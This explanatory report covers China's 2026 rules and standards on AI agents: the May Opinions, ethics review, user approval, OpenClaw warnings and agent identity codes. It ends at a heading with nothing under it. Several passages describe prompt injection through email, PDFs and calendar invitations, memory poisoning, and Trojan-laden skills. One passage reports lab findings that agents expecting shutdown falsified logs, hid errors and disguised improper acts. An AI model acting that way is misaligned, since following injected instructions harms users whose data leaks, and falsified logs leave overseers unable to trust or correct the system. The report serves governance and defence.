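# Chinese national rules on AI agents, malicious code, loss of control and emergency stopping

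## How China makes AI rules and which of them bind

China has no general AI law. It regulates AI through statutes on cybersecurity and data, ministry regulations that each cover one topic, technical standards, policy papers and pledges that companies sign. On 3 November 2026 an official of the national planning body promised faster work on a comprehensive AI statute. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise and noted that no such law yet existed. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported no AI law among those that the legislature adopted on 6 November.

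Much of what Chinese authorities wrote in 2026 concerns AI agents (智能体, *zhinengti*), systems that answer questions and also carry out tasks, such as placing orders, sending email, deleting files and running code. Under the official definition, which dates from May 2026, agents are intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" (translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*).

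Four concerns recur in the Chinese texts. The first is agent behaviour, meaning what an agent may decide and do on its own. The second is malicious code, which is software written to intrude on, damage or take over a computer system without permission. The third is loss of control, which ranges from an agent overstepping its authorization to AI that people can no longer restrain. The fourth is emergency stopping, which means halting a system at once, by hand or by an automatic trigger. Whether a company has to act on these concerns depends more on the type of document they appear in than on the wording, and English translations often obscure differences between document types.

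### The bodies behind the texts

China has no dedicated AI regulator. The closest is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which led the drafting of most AI-specific rules. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the CAC also runs the filing system (备案), under which providers register an algorithm or model with the state, often with a security assessment.

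The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and also controls which telecom devices may connect to Chinese networks, so it has authority over phones with built-in agents. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning body whose official spoke on 3 November, supports AI infrastructure. An AI document that it signs is probably about growth as well as control. The Ministry of Public Security, the national police authority, deals with AI-enabled fraud, deepfake offences and cybercrime, often with the CAC.

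TC260 is a national technical committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, including those for AI. It publishes a lot of advice but cannot fine anyone.

### From statute to pledge

Statutes (法) come from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law all apply to AI wherever it involves networks or data. A firm that breaks them risks fines or suspension of its business, and serious cases can lead to prosecution under the Criminal Law. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law deals with AI specifically. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, when the revised law took effect according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. The article commits the state to supporting basic AI research and improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety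 oversight, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. It assigns these tasks to the government rather than to companies, and Legal 500 finds no detailed compliance duties in it, but it gives lower-level rules a legal basis.

The State Council, China's cabinet, can issue administrative regulations, which rank just below statutes. Most AI-specific law takes the form of departmental rules (部门规章), which rank one step lower but still fully bind companies. One or more ministries or agencies issue them, usually under the title "Measures" or "Provisions". An example is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (hereafter the Companion Measures), which govern chatbots that simulate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They took effect on 15 July 2026. Sing Tao Headline's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施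 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had announced eleven days before that date that they would switch off the agent functions of Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's main chatbots, on the day the Measures took effect. Doubao's notice cited product adjustments, but the timing suggests that the Measures were the reason.

The Administrative Penalty Law lets a ministry's departmental rule set only warnings, public criticism and fines up to a ceiling for conduct that no statute or administrative regulation covers. Heavier penalties need a basis in a statute or administrative regulation, which is probably one reason the AI rules keep referring back to the three data and cybersecurity statutes. Documents ranking below a departmental rule (leaving aside local legislation) may not create penalties at all, and this is the most useful distinction for working out whether a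 Chinese AI text binds.

Mandatory national standards, which carry the code GB, are also binding, because the Standardization Law forbids firms to sell products or provide services that fail to meet them. The Standardization Administration of China issues these standards. The AI example is GB 45438-2025, which specifies how providers must label AI-generated content with marks that users can see and identifiers in the file's metadata.

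The next type of document is the policy opinion (意见), in which the State Council or a group of ministries tells the rest of the government what to work towards. The most important text for this report, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents (hereafter the Opinions), is a policy opinion that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued together on 8 May 2026. It carries out a broader policy, the State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025, which CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) presents in English as a programme for faster adoption across nearly every industry. A private firm does not break the law by ignoring the Opinions. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer cited in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, sees them as aimed mainly at governments,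 public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the big platform companies, which need to know how to run pilots and roll out agents.

Recommended national standards (GB/T), such as GB/T 45654-2025 on basic security requirements for generative AI services, are voluntary. But Legal 500 notes that, in practice, regulators and industry use them to judge whether a firm has met its legal duties. Industry association standards are also voluntary. The China Software Industry Association's *智能体行为安全要求* (T/SIA065-2025) sets security requirements for the actions of agents.

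TC260 also publishes practice guides, which are advisory and can be issued faster than standards because they skip the long standard-setting procedure. One covers emergency response for generative AI services. Companies face no penalty for not consulting it, but Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）* suggests that they do so when they draw up their own incident plans for agents.

The AI Safety Governance Framework (the Safety Framework) is also non-binding. TC260 published it in 2024 as a catalogue of AI risks with suggested responses and revised it in September 2025. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes. The Safety Framework has its influence indirectly, when drafters of rules and standards borrow from it.

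Industry pledges are at the bottom of the hierarchy. On 4 November 2026, twenty organizations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant Group, launched a Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), it includes commitments to monitor agents in operation and to install circuit breakers (熔断) that cut them off automatically when they behave abnormally. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported that an earlier pact, released by the China Internet Association in July, covers personal information and includes Baidu among its participants. A signatory that breaks such a pledge risks embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of officials, but the pledge gives regulators no new power to fine it.

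### How soft texts harden

This hierarchy is legally accurate but slightly misleading about how Chinese regulation works, because lower-ranking texts contribute to higher-ranking ones.

The definition of an agent is an example of this process. The Opinions, which carry no penalties, defined the term in May. On 6 November MIIT published a notice on devices that come with agents already installed. The definition quoted in ITHome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配* exactly matches the Chinese text of the Opinions that Sinocism reproduces. A notice (通知) is a low-ranking document and cannot create a fine. But this one concerns network-access testing, which a phone must pass before its maker can obtain a licence to connect it to Chinese networks. Makers of phones, tablets and wearables must now verify during that testing that the agent and device work together properly. A maker that refuses faces no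 new penalty, but it may be unable to sell its phone.

Under the same notice, makers should refer to (参考) the national standards on agent interconnection when they give each agent a unique identity code. This wording is weaker than "comply with", but a manufacturer waiting for a licence has little reason to test whether it can depart from the standards.

The November pledge also has ties to the state. Article 13 of the Opinions encourages associations and major companies to write self-regulatory rules together. Companies signed the pledge voluntarily, but its lead author was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) identifies as a research institute under MIIT, the companies' regulator. CAICT will also help build the database of agent versions and compatible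 devices that goes with the ministry's notice, according to Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规*.

The Opinions are not a regulation, though English-language coverage has often treated them as one. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reported that healthcare and public safety "will face mandatory standards", along with filing requirements and product recalls. In Article 3 of the Opinions, the three agencies only support the writing of mandatory standards in such sectors. Article 11 does provide for filing, testing and recalls, but "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so the power to impose them has to come from another text. Calling the Opinions "draft regulations" is also wrong, because the three agencies issued them in final form.

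The English terms used in official media don't reliably show whether a document is binding either. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reasonably calls the Opinions "guidelines", but it uses the same word for the 2026 ethics review measures, which make review compulsory. Chinese lawyers also use terms loosely. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* abbreviates the Opinions to "the new agent rules", although the same passage acknowledges that they are a policy document. The Chinese title is a better guide, and the form of publication is better still, because a departmental rule appears as a numbered order that the head of the issuing body signs.

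### One topic at a time

China arrived at this patchwork by regulating each kind of AI as it became a public concern. Lawyers call the method "small-incision" legislation.

The first rules came in 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees next in a feed. The CAC worried about their power over public opinion, so it required providers whose services could sway or mobilize the public to file their algorithms and undergo security assessments. It also gave users the right to turn off personalization. Provisions on deep synthesis, meaning AI that generates or alters images, sound, video and text, took effect in 2023. They divided duties among the service provider, the company supplying the technology and the user, and required real-name verification and the marking of synthetic content.

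China issued Interim Measures for generative AI later in 2023, after large language models became publicly available. The measures cover the lawfulness of training data, content review and complaint handling. They reuse the 2022 filing system, and later rules have mostly built on existing ones too. Labelling measures came into force on 1 September 2025, together with the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025.

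Two more followed in 2026. Since March, trial measures on ethics review have required organizations to set up internal ethics committees, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings may also need review by outside experts. The Companion Measures took effect in July, less than seven months after the CAC released a draft for comment in late December 2025, which shows how fast a departmental rule can move. Global Times' *China’s cyberspace authority releases draft measures to regulate anthropomorphic AI interaction services* covered the draft, and five agencies issued the final text in April. A rule on digital virtual humans was still at the consultation stage when Legal 500 surveyed the field.

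Wang argues that AI products change too quickly for broad rules, so "small incisions", or narrow rules, should deal with typical risks first, while policy documents and later legislation bring together the common legal questions. Under this approach, coverage depends on which earlier topic a new product resembles. There is no departmental rule specifically on agents, but they resemble several earlier topics. An agent that chats with the public and produces text falls under the generative AI measures. If it acts as a devoted friend, the Companion Measures apply as well. But the generative AI measures apply only to services for the public in China, so they don't cover an agent that a bank runs purely for its own staff, even if it can move money. The bank still has to obey the cybersecurity and data statutes and its financial regulator.

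The table below lists the texts most relevant to agents, with the latest reported status of each. Several of these statuses date from early November 2026.

| Text | Date | Issuer | Status | Which of the four notions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | In force 1 January 2026 | National People's Congress Standing Committee | In force; statute | Malicious code; AI risk in general terms |
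| Interim Measures on generative AI services | 2023 | CAC with other agencies | In force; departmental rule | Agent behaviour, in services for the public |
| Measures on AI ethics review (trial) | In force March 2026 | MIIT with other agencies | In force; review compulsory | Agent behaviour; loss of control |
| Companion Measures | Issued April 2026; in force 15 July 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | In force; departmental rule | Agent behaviour, in human-like services |
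| The Opinions | 8 May 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | Issued; policy document, no penalties | All four |
| Notice on devices with agents | 6 November 2026 | MIIT | Issued; works through network-access testing | Agent behaviour |
| Mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security | No date | Standardization Administration of China would issue them | Planned, with support from the Opinions | Open |
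| T/SIA065-2025, security of agent actions | 10 October 2025 | China Software Industry Association | Voluntary standard | Agent behaviour |
| Practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services | Available by 2026 | TC260 | Advisory | Emergency stopping, as part of incident response |
| Safety Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Central government; TC260 published the earlier versions | Advisory | Agent behaviour; loss of control |
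| Pact on personal information and agents | July 2026 | China Internet Association | Industry pledge | Agent behaviour |
| Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development | 4 November 2026 | CAICT and companies, 20 organizations in all | Industry pledge | Agent behaviour; loss of control; emergency stopping |
| General AI law | No official draft | National People's Congress would pass it | Planned | Open |

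## What agents may decide and do

The Opinions of May 2026 are the fullest official account of how much an agent may do without asking anyone, but Article 6, which divides decisions between people and agents, is only two sentences long in Geopolitechs's English translation. A CAC official told the press that the three agencies wrote the document because agents combine high autonomy with high permission levels, which creates risks of privacy leaks, unauthorized operations and uncontrolled behaviour.

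### What counts as an agent

The official definition requires a system to autonomously perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute. The Chinese sentence, which Sinocism reproduces, joins the five abilities with "and", so a system that lacks one presumably falls outside the definition. But the agencies set no minimum for any ability, and the definition doesn't distinguish degrees of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a framework published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes five levels and treats the level as the developer's choice, separate from the system's capability.

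A plain chatbot is outside the definition because it produces text and leaves any action to a person. It probably becomes an agent once its provider lets it book trains as well as recommend them. A People's Daily commentary argued that a fault in a system that operates computers directly does more damage than a wrong answer.

Scripted automation fails the test for the opposite reason. A macro that moves every attachment with "invoice" in its name to a folder acts without deciding anything. If the firm adds a language model that works out which attachments are invoices and what to do with them next, the combination probably passes.

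Article 16 promotes "software engineering agents" that handle the whole development process, from analysing requirements to generating and testing code. A tool that only suggests the next line for the programmer to accept is hard to call an agent, because it executes nothing.

Robots can also be agents. Article 24 encourages the use of "embodied agents", which have a physical body, for cleaning, warehousing and elderly care, and Article 31 adds disaster rescue and handling hazardous materials. A factory arm that repeats one programmed weld is not an agent. Article 17 refers to integrating agents with industrial robots, which implies that the agent is the system that makes the decisions and the robot is the equipment it controls.

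The definition does not depend on who uses the system, so a bank's in-house agent counts even though the generative AI measures don't apply to it.

### Three kinds of decision

In Article 6, the agencies ask for clear boundaries between three kinds of decisions: those only the user may make, which an agent can at most prepare; those the agent may make once the user has authorized them; and those the agent may make by itself. They also ask for a definition of the permissions each kind requires.

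Article 6 gives no test or examples for telling them apart, and it has nothing on sums of money, the sensitivity of data or whether anyone can reverse the act. It also doesn't name who should draw the boundaries, which leaves developers to do it until a standard or a regulator does. Geopolitechs lists questions that product makers now face and that Article 6 leaves open, such as whether an agent may place orders, delete files, email customers or approve loans.

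The user keeps the right to know about decisions that an agent takes by itself, and the right to make the final decision. A developer therefore can't put an act beyond the user's control by classing it as autonomous. If an agent moves a meeting, the user can see the change later and move it back, but if it sends money to a stranger, telling the user afterwards is of little use. When an act can't be undone, the right to make the final decision matters only if the user can step in beforehand, and then the agent is not really deciding by itself.

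Agents must also stay within the scope of the user's authorization. This is easy to check when the instruction is precise, such as booking a window seat on tomorrow morning's flight from Beijing to Hangzhou. Yicai's opinion article *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), which gives this example, argues that clear and specific authorization should be the basic rule for agents. It concedes that a single blanket authorization may not match what a particular task involves, and that it may then be hard to establish what the user agreed to.

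The same Yicai article discusses whether the user's consent is enough when an agent operates another company's app, a question Article 6 does not address. In individual unfair-competition cases, Chinese courts have also required the platform's consent, a rule known as dual authorization (双重授权). The article opposes extending this rule to all agents. Under China's data statutes, the relevant consent is that of the person whose information it is. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, forbids taking another firm's data by fraud, coercion or bypassing technical protections, but does not generally require the platform's prior permission. Under dual authorization, an agent without the platform's consent could not lawfully press a button that its user could. Platforms also have a legitimate concern, as the article acknowledges, because large-scale automated use can disrupt their risk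 controls. The Opinions protect users from agents that exceed their authorization, but don't specify when a platform may refuse an agent that the user has authorized.

### Guardrails and records

The agencies rely on technical safeguards and review as well as on the user. Article 7 calls for embedded rules and behavioural guardrails, which are limits in the software that keep an agent within the law even when its plan would break it. Article 2 supports tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from abnormal behaviour. Article 10 adds joint review by people and machines, partly to stop others from using agents for automated attacks and fraud.

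Some of the limits concern agents' influence over people. Under Article 5, agents should not use their data advantages or human-like manner to spread harmful values or exploit users, and developers should guard against addiction and emotional dependence among minors and the elderly. The Companion Measures turn some of these concerns into binding duties for the services they cover. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports, for example, that providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. The final version of the measures explicitly exempts everyday productivity assistants, so an ordinary office agent is not affected.

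In the Opinions, the agencies say they want to "explore" using blockchain and similar technologies to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable, but only in key application scenarios. The Opinions don't specify which events to log or how long to keep the logs. They also don't give users a right to read the logs, although the right to know would be hard to exercise without it.

### Tiers by scenario

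Under Article 11, the strictness of supervision depends on where an agent works and what effects it could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses to permit, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls where other law provides for them. For lower-risk fields such as daily entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment by companies, reporting of information, management by platforms and industry self-regulation.

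There is no list of sensitive sectors. The best clue is the list of sectors for which Article 3 supports mandatory standards, such as healthcare and transport. Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment for finance, energy, government services and the courts, which is plausible but goes beyond the wording. There is even less guidance on agents that fall between entertainment and the sensitive sectors. An agent that screens job applicants, for example, is not entertainment and isn't obviously in a sensitive sector, but it can deprive someone of a livelihood.

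Articles 12 and 14 put some outside pressure on developers in the lower tier. The agencies encourage third-party testing of agents' functions, quality and compliance, with mutual recognition of the results, so that customers can compare products. They also want industry bodies to run voluntary credit evaluations that count concealed defects and false advertising against a company. A developer that stays out of both schemes risks losing customers.

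### An office agent at work

Suppose an employee of a trading company tells an agent to clear her inbox and deal with anything due today. The agent reads her mail, deletes files it considers duplicates, pays a supplier's invoice and submits a form to a government office. The table gives the class that seems to fit each act best. These classifications are inferences, because the Opinions do not classify specific acts.

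| Act | Most natural class | What the Opinions leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Left to the agent once the user has connected the mailbox | Whether connecting it once covers every message, including other people's personal data |
| Deleting files | Left to the agent if the user can restore them; otherwise needs authorization | Whether reversibility matters at all |
| Paying an invoice | Needs authorization | Whether a standing instruction is enough, and up to what amount |
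| Submitting a government form | Preparation left to the agent; submission reserved to the user or subject to authorization | Which acts, if any, only a person may perform |

Outsiders can reach an agent through the mail it reads. Mondaq describes attackers who hide instructions in an email or PDF so that a company's agent collects customer data and sends it to an outside mailbox. The employee authorized the agent to read the mail but not to send the data, so under Article 6 the agent has exceeded its authorization, even though the instruction arrived in a message it was allowed to open. Sorting acts one by one misses this risk, because reading mail looks harmless on its own and the danger comes from the sequence of acts.

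The natural dividing line for deletion is whether the employee can get the files back. Article 2 partly supports this, since the agencies want tools that can recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. A lawyer's June 2026 Mondaq article on approval procedures is stricter. It groups deleting and overwriting files with changes to live systems, and advises companies to have IT and information security staff approve them first. An agent should never be able to delete audit logs on its own.

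Payment can't be reserved entirely for the user, because Article 22 promotes agents for bill payment and online shopping. The Opinions could be read as requiring the user to authorize each payment, or as allowing a general authorization, such as an instruction to pay known suppliers up to a set sum. The Mondaq lawyer would let the agent gather the documents and calculate the amount, but would not normally let it complete a payment from start to finish. The department concerned would check the payment first, then finance would check it again, and management would be involved above a threshold.

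Under the Opinions, submitting a government form is not a decision reserved to the user, though it is the best candidate for one because whoever submits a form usually vouches for its contents. Article 29 instead deals with agents that help officials process applications and answer questions about policy. For submissions to regulators, the Mondaq lawyer recommends joint approval by the business side, the legal and compliance departments and management.

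The example also shows a gap between Article 6 and Article 11. The agent falls in the lighter tier because its scenario is office work, but two of its four acts move money or make statements to the state. Nothing in the Opinions raises the tier because of what an agent does within a low-risk setting. The Opinions also don't define who the "user" is. The employee gave the instruction, but the money belongs to the company, which may never have allowed her to approve that payment herself. In practice, the company will have to decide through its internal rules whose authorization counts.

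### Ethics review of highly autonomous systems

Some developers must meet binding requirements before they release their agents. Ten departments, led by MIIT, issued the trial Measures on AI ethics review on 20 March 2026, and the final Chinese text took effect the same day. The Measures became public in early April, when Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported their release. They cover AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks, including risks to human dignity, public order, life and health. They therefore regulate how organizations build an agent and don't classify what it later does in an office. Companies that buy a finished product are probably not their main target, although the Mondaq lawyer advises them to consider ethics review where an agent affects employment, consumers' rights or vulnerable people.

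Review is compulsory for projects within this scope, but the Measures may rank lower than their title suggests. They carry the number of a joint ministerial document (工信部联科〔2026〕75号) rather than a ministerial order. They also set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and other laws, so a penalty depends on whether the conduct also breaches one of them.

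The head of a project applies to the organization's ethics committee or, if there is none, to an outside service centre. The application describes the algorithms, the data, the intended users and the plans for controlling risk and handling emergencies. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members must attend the meeting, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. Under Article 15, it considers, among other things, whether users can control, guide and intervene in the system's basic operations, whether there is a plan for continuous monitoring and whether the logs are detailed enough to trace each stage. The committee normally reviews the project again at least once a year and can suspend or end it.

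The official list of projects that need a second review by outside experts includes the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or personal health risks. After the internal committee has passed such a project, the developer applies to the provincial authorities, or to the relevant ministry if it is a central state-owned enterprise or belongs directly to a central body. The expert panel then has 30 days to judge whether the first review was compliant and reasonable. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months, and if the risks change substantially, the developer has to go through both reviews again.

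Neither the Measures nor the list gives a threshold for "a high degree of autonomy". An agent that adjusts patients' medication would almost certainly qualify. The office agent probably would not, since a wrong payment harms nobody's health. But the Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security, so whether an agent with wide access to a company's systems qualifies is open to argument. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, notes that two state-linked institutes plan supporting standards on risk assessment and review procedures, which may reduce this uncertainty.

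Article 26 exempts a project from the second review if a registration, filing or approval system for deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI already covers it and checks ethics compliance. Many agents run on models that their providers have filed as generative AI services. Whether those agents are exempt depends on how thoroughly the filing process examines ethics.

The draft of August 2025, which CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) presents in English, already contained the exemption, the six-month interval and the same three categories on the list. Other parts of the final version are stricter. The draft required only organizations "with the necessary prerequisites" to set up a committee, and Concordia AI points out that this condition has been removed. The duty now follows the general science ethics rules,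 but it is not universal, because Article 12 still provides for organizations without a committee. A service centre may no longer conduct both the first and the second review of the same project. The draft's penalty clause named only the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, and the final version adds the three data and cybersecurity statutes.

Concordia AI considers the changes minor, but it doesn't list one that is important for agents. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of intended use, misuse and abuse, while the final text mentions only the risks of the expected application. The developer of an agent that can run code or send thousands of messages therefore no longer has to explain, when applying, what happens if someone uses it for another purpose, though the committee could still ask. The draft also expected developers to be able to take timely remedial measures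 in an emergency. Under the final text, reviewers check that a plan exists.

The strictness of the reviews will depend on who runs them. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), MIIT started a pilot programme in May to find workable ways of applying the Measures, in the provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones.

### Whether user approval works

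Both the Opinions and the ethics review assume that a person who can intervene will do so sensibly. The usual objection is that people stop reading what they are approving. An agent may take dozens of steps to clear one inbox, and an employee who has approved the first twenty without trouble is unlikely to study the next.

There are still good reasons to give users the final say. The Mondaq lawyer observes that a company can hardly escape liability for harm by attributing an agent's act to the AI itself, and a genuine approval procedure is evidence that the company took care. The user's right to make the final decision also obliges developers to build in a point at which someone can refuse. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think fears of runaway agents are exaggerated, because people can impose hard limits such as spending ceilings, access permissions and shutdown. That is a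 reasonable argument for human authority but a weak one for approval prompts, because a prompt, unlike a spending ceiling, works only if someone is watching.

The Mondaq lawyer, who designs these procedures for companies, takes the objection seriously, warning that too many approvals lead to alert fatigue and mechanical consent. The lawyer would let agents do low-risk work without asking, with samples checked afterwards. Signs of mechanical consent include approval rates that stay close to 100 per cent, very short decision times and comment fields that are always blank. This account rests on professional judgement, and the article gives no figures on how often mechanical consent occurs.

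Careful reading doesn't always catch a bad recommendation either. In a hypothetical case on Mondaq, an attacker corrupts a finance assistant, which then recommends urgent payment of a forged invoice. A manager finds the explanation convincing and approves the transfer. The agent's part is then harder to detect because the records show a human decision. The transfer would formally comply with Article 6, since the manager knew of the payment and made the final decision.

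Laboratory work from 2026 makes this scenario more credible. According to a summary by Concordia AI, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models as agents in dilemmas where only a malicious act would complete the task. Eight of the models misbehaved in more than 65 per cent of cases, and agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors. A team around Yang Min of Fudan University found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised improper actions as legitimate. The dilemmas were artificial, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary office work, and neither experiment measured how people approve requests. But the experiments do show that an approver who relies on the agent's own account may be misled.

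The objection is therefore strong against approval of long sequences and much weaker against approval of a few serious acts. Consistent with this, the Mondaq lawyer recommends that each request show what the agent is about to do, with which data, and whether anyone can reverse it. The lawyer also recommends that the system refuse by default if nobody answers, and that it tie each approval to one exact action so that an agent can't obtain consent for one thing and do another. The Opinions don't require any of these measures. With such a system, the trading company's employee would not have to approve every email, but the agent would have to stop for approval before the payment and again before the government form.

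## Technical standards for agents

Under the Opinions, an agent should stay within its user's authorization, but this is hard to test. An inspector can more easily check whether the maker switched off file deletion by default, or whether last month's activity log still exists. During 2026, Chinese standards bodies, research institutes and companies wrote a series of documents that move from general duties towards such checks. Nearly all are advisory. The main exception is a mandatory standard that is still only a project, according to the latest available reports.

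### OpenClaw and the official warnings

The work became urgent because of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computer or a rented server. It connects a language model to the machine's files, browser and command line, and its owner instructs it through chat apps such as WeChat and DingTalk. Chinese users call it "the lobster" (龙虾). Wei Kai, Shi Lin and colleagues (2026), in a guide to the risks of such agents for the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), report that by spring 2026 the big Chinese cloud companies offered one-click installation and that banks, manufacturers and government offices were running pilots.

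On 11 March MIIT's platform for sharing vulnerability information published six dos and six don'ts for OpenClaw users. The AIIA issued a notice the next day, and the national centre that circulates cybersecurity alerts (国家网络与信息安全信息通报中心) followed with its own warning on 13 March. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, also issued warnings, as Xinhua reported in May, and the national computer virus centre found many counterfeit OpenClaw "skills" containing Trojans. A skill is an add-on package that equips the agent for a new task, so anyone who installs a fake one may give the attacker whatever access the agent has.

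Between 14 and 28 April, the national vulnerability database CNNVD recorded 111 flaws linked to OpenClaw, or about seven a day. They ranged from access-control errors to critical code issues. The total does not measure how many break-ins occurred. It probably reflects the number of people looking for flaws as well as the weakness of the software, since popular open-source programs attract more scrutiny.

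The March notices dealt with one product, but the AIIA guide also covers customized versions and home-grown agents with a similar design. gmt8press' *OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide officially released* (2026) dates the guide to 10 April. The guide's checklists divide the work from installation to removal between provider and user. CAICT, Tencent Cloud, Baidu and Huawei were among the organizations that wrote it. The guide has no legal force, but it is one of the most specific Chinese texts on agents.

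### TC260's study of agent threats

TC260 published a 90-page study of agent safety the same spring. It maps the risks onto four agent capabilities (perception, planning, memory and action) and identifies 11 threats, with countermeasures. Concordia AI, a member of TC260's working group on AI safety, sees the study as a shift from ad hoc warnings about OpenClaw to more systematic governance.

Mondaq, rather than TC260, describes some cases that show why it helps to separate the capabilities. An instruction hidden on a web page enters through perception. A doctored calendar invitation can change an approval agent's priorities so that it approves payments more readily, which is a planning fault. If someone keeps feeding false fares to a travel-booking agent, this corrupts its memory, and the damage may only show in a later conversation. A customer-service agent that issues refunds when it should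 only look up orders has too much power to act. Better filtering of web pages would help with the first case but would not prevent the refunds.

Most of the study concerns near-term risks such as data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread between systems. Its countermeasures also include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in the system, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about loss of human control.

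The study is not binding, but in it TC260 proposes a work programme of eight new standards and prioritises six of them over the next one to two years. Their subjects include security testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the classification of agent applications by security. A basic security framework is first on the list, and Concordia AI considers it the most likely to appear soon.

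### Identity codes

China quickly issued a series of national standards on how agents identify themselves and connect with each other, titled *Artificial Intelligence: Agent Interconnection* (GB/Z 185-2026). Sources differ on its date. iXBT, a Russian technology site, gives 22 May, while etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service, reported the market regulator's announcement on 26 June. Some accounts treat it as a July standard, probably because a meeting to promote it took place on 21 July. Most sources count seven parts. Ma Aiping (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counts eight but names the same seven subjects.

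Each agent receives a unique code under the national system of object identifiers. Yesky's *各自为战vs统一协同* explains that the code has two levels, one for the agent itself and one for each running instance. An investigator should therefore be able to tell one copy of an office agent from another. The standards also cover registering agents, issuing credentials such as public-key certificates, and suspending, restoring or withdrawing an agent's identity. Agents should authenticate themselves before they interact, and their credentials help determine what they may access. Another part sets the data formats for retrieving a list of available tools and calling one of them.

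At the July meeting, the organizers issued the first codes, more than 2,000, to agents in key industries, according to etnet. The series does not require anyone to apply for a code, because GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, which has even less weight than a recommended standard. Makers of phones and wearables have a stronger reason to use the codes, since MIIT's November notice refers them to these standards. The market regulator intends to make the identity-code part a mandatory standard "at an appropriate time" (適時), but gave no date.

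An identity code helps establish which agent did something and who is responsible for it, but it does not make the agent behave well. An agent with a valid certificate can still follow a malicious instruction it found in an email.

### The planned mandatory standard

In a notice dated 27 June 2026 (国标委发〔2026〕41号), the Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委) ordered work on a binding standard to be called Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications (智能体应用安全基本要求). It is first on a list of 29 projects, most of which concern physical products such as woodworking saws, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs.

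The CAC is in charge of the project and has entrusted the technical work to TC260. China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT are drafting the text. They have 18 months, until late December 2027, to write a draft, collect comments and take it through technical review.

No text of the standard appears to be public, not even a draft for comment. The notice gives the title, schedule and drafters, but no security requirements. Press reports on the standard's content therefore describe its aims.

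The standard is meant to focus on agent products and services for the public, according to a newspaper report that Xinhua carried on 28 July. The drafters are supposed to turn the government's red lines into technical requirements that companies can implement and testers can check. The standard should then serve as a basis for supervision, market access and testing. The risks it is meant to address are information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departure from the user's intent. If the drafters keep the focus on public products and services, the standard will not cover companies' internal agents.

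The same report calls this the world's first mandatory standard on agent security, but that claim is premature because nobody has published the standard yet. The project is different from everything else in this field because companies will have to comply with the finished standard.

### The deployment guidelines of 1 July

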